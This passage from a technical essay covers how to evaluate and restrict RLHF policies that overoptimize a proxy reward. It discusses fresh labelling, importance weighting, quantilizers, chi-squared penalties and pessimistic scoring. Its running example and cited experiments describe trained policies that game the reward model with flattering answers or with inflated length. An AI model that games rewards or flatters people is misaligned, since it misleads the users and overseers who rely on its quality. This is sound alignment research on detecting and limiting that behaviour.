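Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of receiving a label vary from output to output. The developer chooses a probability $p(y)$ for each of $N$ outputs and uses it to decide at random whether to label that output. With $\xi_j=1$ for labelled outputs and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{active}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(\tilde y_j)+\frac{\xi_j}{p(\tilde y_j)}\big(g_j-f(\tilde y_j)\big)\right).$$

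Dividing by $p$ makes up for labelling some outputs less often, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every probability is above zero. Its variance is

$$\frac1N\left(\operatorname{Var}(g)+E\left[(g-f)^2\left(\frac1{p}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

The best rule makes $p$ proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error. In some experiments, Zrnic and Candès needed less than a fifth as many labels as classical methods. But the developer has to predict where the proxy's errors are large, and optimization selects for answers whose errors look small.

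For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès suggest measuring uncertainty by how close the predicted probability is to 0.5. If a developer applied this to the proxy scores in the running example, plain answers (0.55) would look very uncertain and flattering answers (0.95) nearly certain. The table shows the result for 10,000 outputs and an average of 500 labels.

| How the developer chooses outputs | Chance of labelling a flattering answer | Standard error |
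|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for all | 5.0% | 0.027 |
| In proportion to apparent uncertainty | 1.7% | 0.046 |
| Average of those two chances | 3.3% | 0.033 |
| In proportion to the true size of errors | 7.1% | 0.024 |

In this example, knowing the errors perfectly would reduce the standard error only slightly, but being confidently wrong about them increases it by 70%. With more extreme scores, the standard error can increase without limit. A rule that gives some outputs no chance of being labeled would create a structural violation, which is the problem the new labels are meant to remove.

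Every output therefore needs a minimum chance of selection. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) mix the uncertainty-based rule with one that gives every output an equal chance, in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. If the equal-chance rule has weight $\rho$ in the mixture, each output's chance is at least $\rho$ times its chance under that rule alone, so the variance is at most roughly $1/\rho$ times the variance under equal chances. In their test on an American post-election survey, a model trained on little data gave poor uncertainty scores, and using those scores to direct labels did worse than choosing people at random. The mixture did better than either method.

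They choose $\rho$ by predicting the variance of each mixture, allowing for errors in the prediction. Predictions based on old labels would be misleading for an optimized policy, so it makes sense to label a first batch in which every output has the same chance of selection, and use it to learn where the proxy goes wrong. A simple random sample is enough for many evaluations. In this example, labelling exactly 500 outputs at random, instead of deciding separately whether to label each one, gives a standard error of 0.018, lower than any in the table.

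### Pooling labels from several checkpoints

A developer who labels outputs throughout training ends up with batches from several checkpoints. Suppose a fraction $\gamma$ of all the labels comes from the current policy $\pi$ and the rest from older policies with combined distribution $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The labelled outputs then follow the mixture $\gamma\pi+(1-\gamma)\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the weight of an output is

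$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\gamma\,\pi(y)+(1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\le\frac1\gamma.$$

This has the same form as the relative weights discussed earlier, which introduced bias because the labelled data came only from the old policy. Here the denominator is the true distribution of the labelled data, so the estimate is unbiased.

With 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones, $\gamma$ is 1/11 and no weight exceeds 11. The earlier bound on the variance of the correction, the cap divided by the number of labels, is now $11/1{,}100$, or 1/100. The 100 new labels alone would give the same bound, and the old labels improve on it wherever they are relevant. The pooled labels have an effective sample size of 955 for the lightly trained policy that gives plain and polished answers half the time each, but only 159 for the policy that flatters 60% of the time.

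To use these weights, the developer must compute each labelled output's probability under every checkpoint in the pool. Raters must also apply the same standards to each batch. If they become stricter over time, older labels will make the current policy look too good.

### Fresh labels in preference training

Recent experiments on preference training also support collecting fresh labels, although they measure how well the trained policies perform, not how accurately they can be evaluated. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between pairs of answers. A reward model simulated these choices; it was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. When all the pairs came from the starting model, training took more than 200,000 choices to reach the win rate that their best method reached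 with fewer than 20,000.

That method updated the policy after every 64 choices and drew new pairs from the updated policy. It also picked the pair of answers whose outcome was most uncertain, so fresh labels account for only part of the tenfold saving. A simpler comparison changed only the source of the pairs. It switched to the latest policy every 25,600 choices and retrained from the start on all the choices so far. This also did much better than labelling only the starting model's answers, and according to Asghari and colleagues the benefit grows with more frequent switching. Their claim of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves.

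Labels that are efficient for training may not be suitable for evaluation. Asghari and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and always labelled the pair with the highest uncertainty. Once the answers were generated, no other pair could be labelled, so reweighting can't turn the labelled pairs into a random sample of the policy's answers. The developer needs a separate random batch for evaluation. Asghari and colleagues used such a batch to measure win rates, on 1,000 prompts that they had not used for training or for choosing settings.

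Pooling helps in training too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round they collected simulated preferences over the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds gave better policies than those trained on only the latest round's labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four.

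New labels did not reliably fix a policy that had already overoptimized. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original model, using the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. New labels are therefore more useful before heavy optimization than after it.

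### When to label again

A simple rule for evaluation follows from the effective share of the labels, which is at most $\exp(-\mathrm{KL})$ and equals $\exp(-2\,\mathrm{KL})$ under the normal tilt. Suppose the last batch had $n$ labels and the evaluation needs at least the equivalent of $m$. Under the tilt, the developer should label again when the KL divergence of the current policy from the last labelled checkpoint reaches

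$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\log\frac nm.$$

With 1,000 labels and a minimum of 200, that is 0.8 nats. Even if the weights were as uniform as possible, the effective number of labels would fall below the minimum at 1.6 nats.

The developer must measure the divergence from the last labelled checkpoint, not from the starting model, because divergences don't add. Under the normal tilt, the average proxy score rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so two steps of 0.8 nats in the same direction end 3.2 nats from the starting model, not 1.6. A developer who labels the starting model and then the checkpoint at 0.8 nats can train to 3.2 nats before needing a third batch of labels.

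The KL divergence can stay small even when a new type of answer becomes common. If training raises a type of answer from one in a million outputs to 5%, and leaves the relative proportions of the others unchanged, the KL divergence is only 0.49 nats. The rule would not trigger new labeling, although none of the existing labels are likely to cover that 5%. It is safer to label again as soon as either the KL divergence or the uncovered share passes its limit. A limit of 0.02 on the uncovered share, for instance, keeps the identification gap below 0.02.

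The KL limit may be too strict to be practical for long answers. Over 500 tokens, 0.8 nats averages 0.0016 nats per token, which training might exceed very early. In that case, the developer can compare policies by type of answer, or stop reweighting and rate a new random sample at each checkpoint whose quality matters.

The proxy itself can remain useful long after reweighting stops working. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, policies trained on the first round of labels kept positive gold scores until the KL divergence reached about 200 nats, and then collapsed. They relabelled after a fixed 6,000 training steps, so their results don't show which KL limit would be best for training.

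If a developer computes a 95% interval at each of ten checkpoints from separate samples, the chance that at least one misses the true value can be as high as $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the ten intervals, so each has at most a 0.5% chance of missing. With 200 labels per checkpoint, this widens the distribution-free margin from 0.10 to 0.12, and about 325 labels per checkpoint would bring it back to 0.10. If the number of checks is not known in advance, the $k$th interval can use an error rate of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, because these rates sum to less than 0.05 for any number of checks.

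Stopping label collection as soon as a result looks good also raises the error rate, even within a single batch. Zrnic and Candès note that some of their results extend to intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously, which would let a developer check the results as labels arrive.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimate adds a further bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate will be about 0.03 too high on average. The developer can remove this bias by rating a new sample of outputs from the chosen checkpoint.

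### Testing whether an old correction still holds

New labels can also test whether the old correction still applies. The developer averages the difference between gold scores and corrected proxy scores on a random sample of new outputs. If these differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting an average shift of $\delta$ with 80% probability, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about

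$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

labels. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 125. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. At this spread, 50 labels would reliably detect a shift of 0.08 and 200 a shift of 0.04, while a shift of 0.02 would take nearly 800.

A passed test is weak evidence if the sample is small. With 50 labels, the test would miss a true shift of 0.05 more than half the time. Reporting the confidence interval for the shift is more informative than reporting only that the test passed. Testing several policies also takes more labels. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies at the 1.25% level, which raises the number of labels needed to detect a shift of 0.05 from 125 to about 180.

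The failure in the running example would be much easier to detect. The old correction gives 0.80 and the true value is 0.38, so even ten random labels would usually reveal the shift.

Errors can also cancel out in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the differences separately in ten groups of outputs. With 200 labels, each group would have 20, enough to detect a shift of about 0.13 in that group. A developer who wants finer detail needs a larger sample.

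### What fresh labels can miss

A random sample describes the policy that produced it, but training may continue while the raters work. If a later checkpoint flatters 70% of the time instead of 60%, the ratings of flattering answers still apply, and the developer can reweight the ratings by the new proportions to estimate an average of 0.34. But if the later checkpoint has learned a new kind of answer, the sample provides no information about it.

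Rare failures are hard to find even if the policy stays the same. If one output in a thousand is dangerous, the probability that a random sample of 200 labeled outputs includes no dangerous ones is $0.999^{200}$, or 82%. It takes about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a developer finds none in 200 labels, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 1.5%.

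Automatic detectors can make the search for dangerous outputs more efficient. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is dangerous, and a detector flags 1% of all outputs and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. About 8% of flagged outputs are dangerous, so labelling 200 of them would find about 16. But the other 20% of dangerous outputs are spread among the outputs the detector didn't flag, where only about 1 in 5,000 is dangerous. Labelling flagged outputs is a good way to find examples of a failure, but it can't establish that the overall rate is low.

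More labels also don't help if the raters are biased. Suppose flattery sways them, and they give flattering answers an average of 0.55 when careful experts would give 0.2. The estimate becomes $0.26+0.60\times0.55=0.59$, so training appears to have raised quality from 0.56. A larger sample would only make the developer more confident in that wrong estimate.

Asghari and colleagues expect this problem to grow as answers become too complex for people to compare. They suggest that an AI system could help, for example by explaining why one answer is better so that a person can check the explanation. Their experiments and those by Wolf and colleagues can't show whether people would judge difficult answers correctly, because the labels came from a reward model. A developer can get some evidence by asking experts to spend much longer on a small random subset of answers and comparing their scores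 with the ordinary ratings.

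## Restricting the policy to what the labels cover

A developer who can't collect new labels can instead keep the policy close enough to the existing labels that they still apply. This works if the restriction caps the importance weights.

### What a cap on the weights guarantees

Suppose no output has an importance weight above $M$, and let $e=E_0|m-f|$ be the proxy's average absolute error on the labelling policy's outputs. The proxy's error in the new policy's average is then at most

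$$\Big|\sum_y\pi(y)\big(m(y)-f(y)\big)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,w(y)\,|m(y)-f(y)|\;\le\;M\,e.$$

With $e=0.05$, a cap of 4 limits the error to 0.20. A cap of 16 limits it to 0.80, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1.

The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the errors. Suppose the proxy is exactly right on 15/16 of the labelling policy's outputs and 0.80 too high on the rest, so $e=0.05$. A policy that produces only the overrated outputs gives them a weight of 16, and the proxy overstates its quality by 0.80. Training against the proxy pushes the policy toward those outputs.

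If the errors are spread more evenly, a second bound is tighter. Let $r$ be the root mean squared error on the labelling policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error under the new policy is at most $r\sqrt{E_0[w^2]}$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls a square root of this kind the coverage coefficient. A cap of 16 on the weights also limits their average square to 16, so with $r=0.05$ the error is at most 0.20.

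Disagreement among raters makes both $e$ and $r$ look larger than they are. If single ratings vary around an output's expected gold score with a standard deviation of 0.2, they differ from the proxy by about 0.16 on average even when the proxy's real error is 0.05. Collecting two independent ratings $g$ and $g'$ of each output corrects this problem for $r$, because the average of $(g-f)(g'-f)$ is an unbiased estimate of $r^2$.

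### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks a base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. This gives outputs in that fraction a weight of $1/q$ and all others a weight of zero. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and MIRI, the research institute where she worked, summarizes the main guarantee in *New paper* (2015). Picking from the top 10% can raise the expected harm from side effects to at most ten times its level under the base policy. If the labelling policy is the base and one in a thousand of its answers is dangerous, at most one in a hundred of the quantilizer's answers is. No other policy that caps weights at $1/q$ has a higher average proxy score, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring outputs as much weight as the cap allows.

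In the running example, suppose the labelling policy gives the same mix of answers to every prompt. The top 30% of answers are the polished ones, so a quantilizer with $q=0.3$ gives only polished answers. Its true average is 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the labelling policy and 0.38 for the optimized policy. About 300 of the 1,000 old labels apply to the quantilizer, all with equal weight.

A developer can closely approximate a quantilizer by sampling 40 answers to each prompt and picking at random from the four with the highest proxy scores. Each sampled answer has at most a one-in-four chance of selection, so no answer can become more than ten times as common as before. Best-of-$n$ keeps only the top answer, so it can make an answer up to $n$ times as common. A quantilizer with the same average rank as best-of-16 can make an answer at most 8.5 times as common.

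The cap has to apply to everything the rater sees, taken together. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a long conversation has a similar problem. A cap of 10 on each of five turns allows a weight of up to 100,000 on the whole conversation.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) argues that a quantilizing agent may give up a lot of observed reward but often gets more true reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the case for quantilizers depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. Quantilizers have the best worst-case guarantee when the proxy can understate performance only by a limited amount but can overstate it by any amount. In the reverse case, either copying the demonstrations or fully optimizing the proxy has a better guarantee.

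Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using neural networks trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Agents that fully optimized the proxy gamed it on every task, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But on two of the tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a network that imitated all the demonstrations. On the third, a hopping robot, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ clearly beat imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong, although the networks only approximated true quantilizers.

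### Why a KL penalty gives no cap

As noted earlier, the KL divergence can stay small when a rare type of answer becomes common, so a KL penalty doesn't cap the weights. Suppose training moves 10% of the policy's outputs into a region that the labelling policy visits once in a million, and leaves the relative proportions of the others unchanged. The KL divergence is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log0.9\approx1.06\text{ nats},$$

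but outputs in the region have weights of 100,000. The average squared weight is about 10,000, so 1,000 old labels have an effective sample size of 0.1. If the proxy overrates these outputs by 0.75, as it does flattering answers, the estimate will almost always be 0.075 too high.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that moving a small share $\alpha$ of outputs into a region with a much smaller probability $p$ adds about $\alpha\log(\alpha/p)$ nats of KL divergence. Since $p$ appears only inside the logarithm, making the region a thousand times rarer would multiply its weights by a thousand but, at $\alpha = 0.1$, add only 0.69 nats.

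A KL penalty discourages extremely improbable text. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The greater risk comes from fluent answers of kinds the old policy rarely gave.

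Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the proxy's scores are unbounded and extreme values are common enough, a policy can reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence. This can't happen when scores are between 0 and 1, but large weights are still a problem.

### Penalizing squared weights

A chi-squared penalty acts on the squared weights instead of their logarithms. The developer maximizes

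$$E_\pi[f]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,E_0\big[(w-1)^2\big],$$

and under the best policy each answer has weight

$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\;1+\frac{f(y)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the weights for each prompt average 1. The weight now grows in a straight line with the proxy score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For proxy scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1+1/\beta$. The corresponding limit for a KL penalty is $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

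Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a similar cap for a penalty that combines the two. The running example shows the difference if one in a million of the labelling policy's answers is flattering:

| $\beta$ | Flattering answers, KL penalty | True quality | Flattering answers, chi-squared penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.65 | 0.0004% | 0.64 |
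| 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.70 | 0.001% | 0.70 |
| 0.015 | 67% | 0.36 | 0.002% | 0.70 |

With $\beta=0.03$, the two penalties work equally well. Halving $\beta$ ruins the KL-penalized policy but barely changes the chi-squared-penalized one. A developer who has no labels on flattering answers can't tell whether a given $\beta$ is too small, so the main advantage of the chi-squared penalty is that a poor choice of $\beta$ does less harm.

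Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, a common way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
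|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The best results of the two methods differ by only 0.7 points, which is well within the noise. χPO does much better when the penalty is weak or training runs too long, although four passes at the standard $\beta$ lowered its win rate too. Part of this advantage arises because the same $\beta$ restricts the policy more in χPO, which stayed closer to the starting model.

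The theory behind χPO limits how far the trained policy can fall short of any other policy. That limit grows with the square root of the ratio of the other policy's average squared weight to the number of labelled comparisons. χPO can therefore compete with every policy that the labels cover well, if $\beta$ is set correctly. But the best $\beta$ depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

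### Scoring uncovered outputs low

Pessimistic training lowers the scores of outputs that the labels don't cover. The simplest rule scores them all zero. The policy's average corrected score is then the lower end of the worst-case interval, so any policy that scores above 0.56 in the running example is a real improvement. The best policy under this rule gives only polished answers and scores 0.70.

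A milder rule lowers scores in proportion to uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, assume that the reward model gives a distribution of possible scores $r$ for each answer. They derive the pessimistic score

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the lowest possible score as $\beta$ shrinks. Suppose four of five reward models give a flattering answer 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.2. The average is 0.80, which beats a polished answer that all five score at 0.75. With $\beta=0.1$, the pessimistic score of the flattering answer is 0.36, and the polished answer wins. If all five models gave the flattering answer 0.95, the formula would leave its score unchanged. It helps only when the models disagree about the answers they overrate.

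Other methods penalize unusual outputs directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-$n$ with a penalty that should be small for the model's typical answers and large for atypical ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes an answer's distance from the starting model's answers, measured using the reward model's internal features. Like the embedding check, these penalties can miss a new kind of answer that lies close to the old ones.

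*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows that such a restriction can have drawbacks. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow instructions whose constraints a program can check. One version of the training, CALIF, gave a bonus to answers whose likelihood under a reference model fell within a chosen range.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Response length |
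|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Bonus for likelihood within a range (CALIF) | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| Bonus for higher likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

CALIF preserved quality but achieved only about a third of the gain in constraint satisfaction. The last row shows that a model can also game likelihood, here with answers more than three times as long as before. Quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit on likelihood, the same as with the constraint reward alone, and to 3.51 without the upper limit.

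### Changing the question

A developer who has already trained a policy beyond its labels can report quality only for the outputs that the labels cover. In the running example, the average quality of those outputs is 0.65. The developer must also report that 60% of the policy's outputs are uncovered, because readers would otherwise compare 0.65 with the old policy's 0.56 and conclude that training had helped.

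The covered average is also a bad target for further training. Because it excludes flattering answers, a policy can raise it by giving fewer plain answers and more flattering ones. At the later checkpoint, where the policy flatters 70% of the time, the covered average rises from 0.65 to 0.67 while true quality falls from 0.38 to 0.34.

Changing what the system does with uncovered outputs is safer. Whenever the new policy produces an answer with a weight above $M$, the system can discard it and return a fresh answer from the labelling policy. No weight in the combined system exceeds $M+1$, so the old labels are enough to evaluate it. In the running example, its average is $0.26+0.60\times0.56$, or about 0.60, a small improvement on 0.56. The developer must keep the old model running and compute a weight for each answer. For long answers, the developer would need to detect uncovered types of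 answer instead of exact texts.

Another option is to evaluate and deploy a milder policy, such as an earlier checkpoint. Suppose again that one in a million old answers is flattering, and take a policy whose probability of each type of answer is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_0\pi}$, halfway between the two policies on a log scale. Only 0.14% of its answers are flattering, so its true quality must lie between 0.605 and 0.607 even if we know nothing about flattering answers.

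That result isn't evidence about the fully optimized policy, whose quality is 0.38. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality has a turning point as selection gets stronger, so a developer can't assume improvement at mild settings will continue.

### What restriction gives up

A cap on the weights limits good new answers as much as bad ones. Suppose one in a million of the labelling policy's answers is unusually helpful and deserves a score of 0.95. With a cap of 10, at most one in 100,000 of the new policy's answers can be of this kind, which adds almost nothing to its average score. Raising that share to half would require a cap of 500,000, which would make the guarantee worthless.

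Huang and colleagues describe a case in which no algorithm could do better. The old policy gives a mediocre answer half the time. It also gives two other answers very rarely, one perfect and one worthless, and the labels may well include neither. If so, no algorithm can tell from the data which of the two is perfect. Their method mostly avoids both and stays competitive with the mediocre answer, while DPO with a weak penalty can put most of its probability on the worthless one.

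Restriction can also make good new answers harder to discover. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) shows that when the objective includes a divergence penalty, some bonuses meant to encourage exploration instead favour answers that the reference model already gives often. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out that choosing among sampled answers works only if the reference model gives good answers often enough for a sample to include them.

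How much a developer loses by restricting the policy therefore depends on how often the old policy already gave the answers the developer wants. In the running example, 30% of its answers were polished, and giving only those raises quality from 0.56 to 0.70 with a maximum weight of 3.3. If the answers the developer wants are much rarer, a restricted policy will hardly improve, and the developer has to label some of these answers before letting the policy give them more often.
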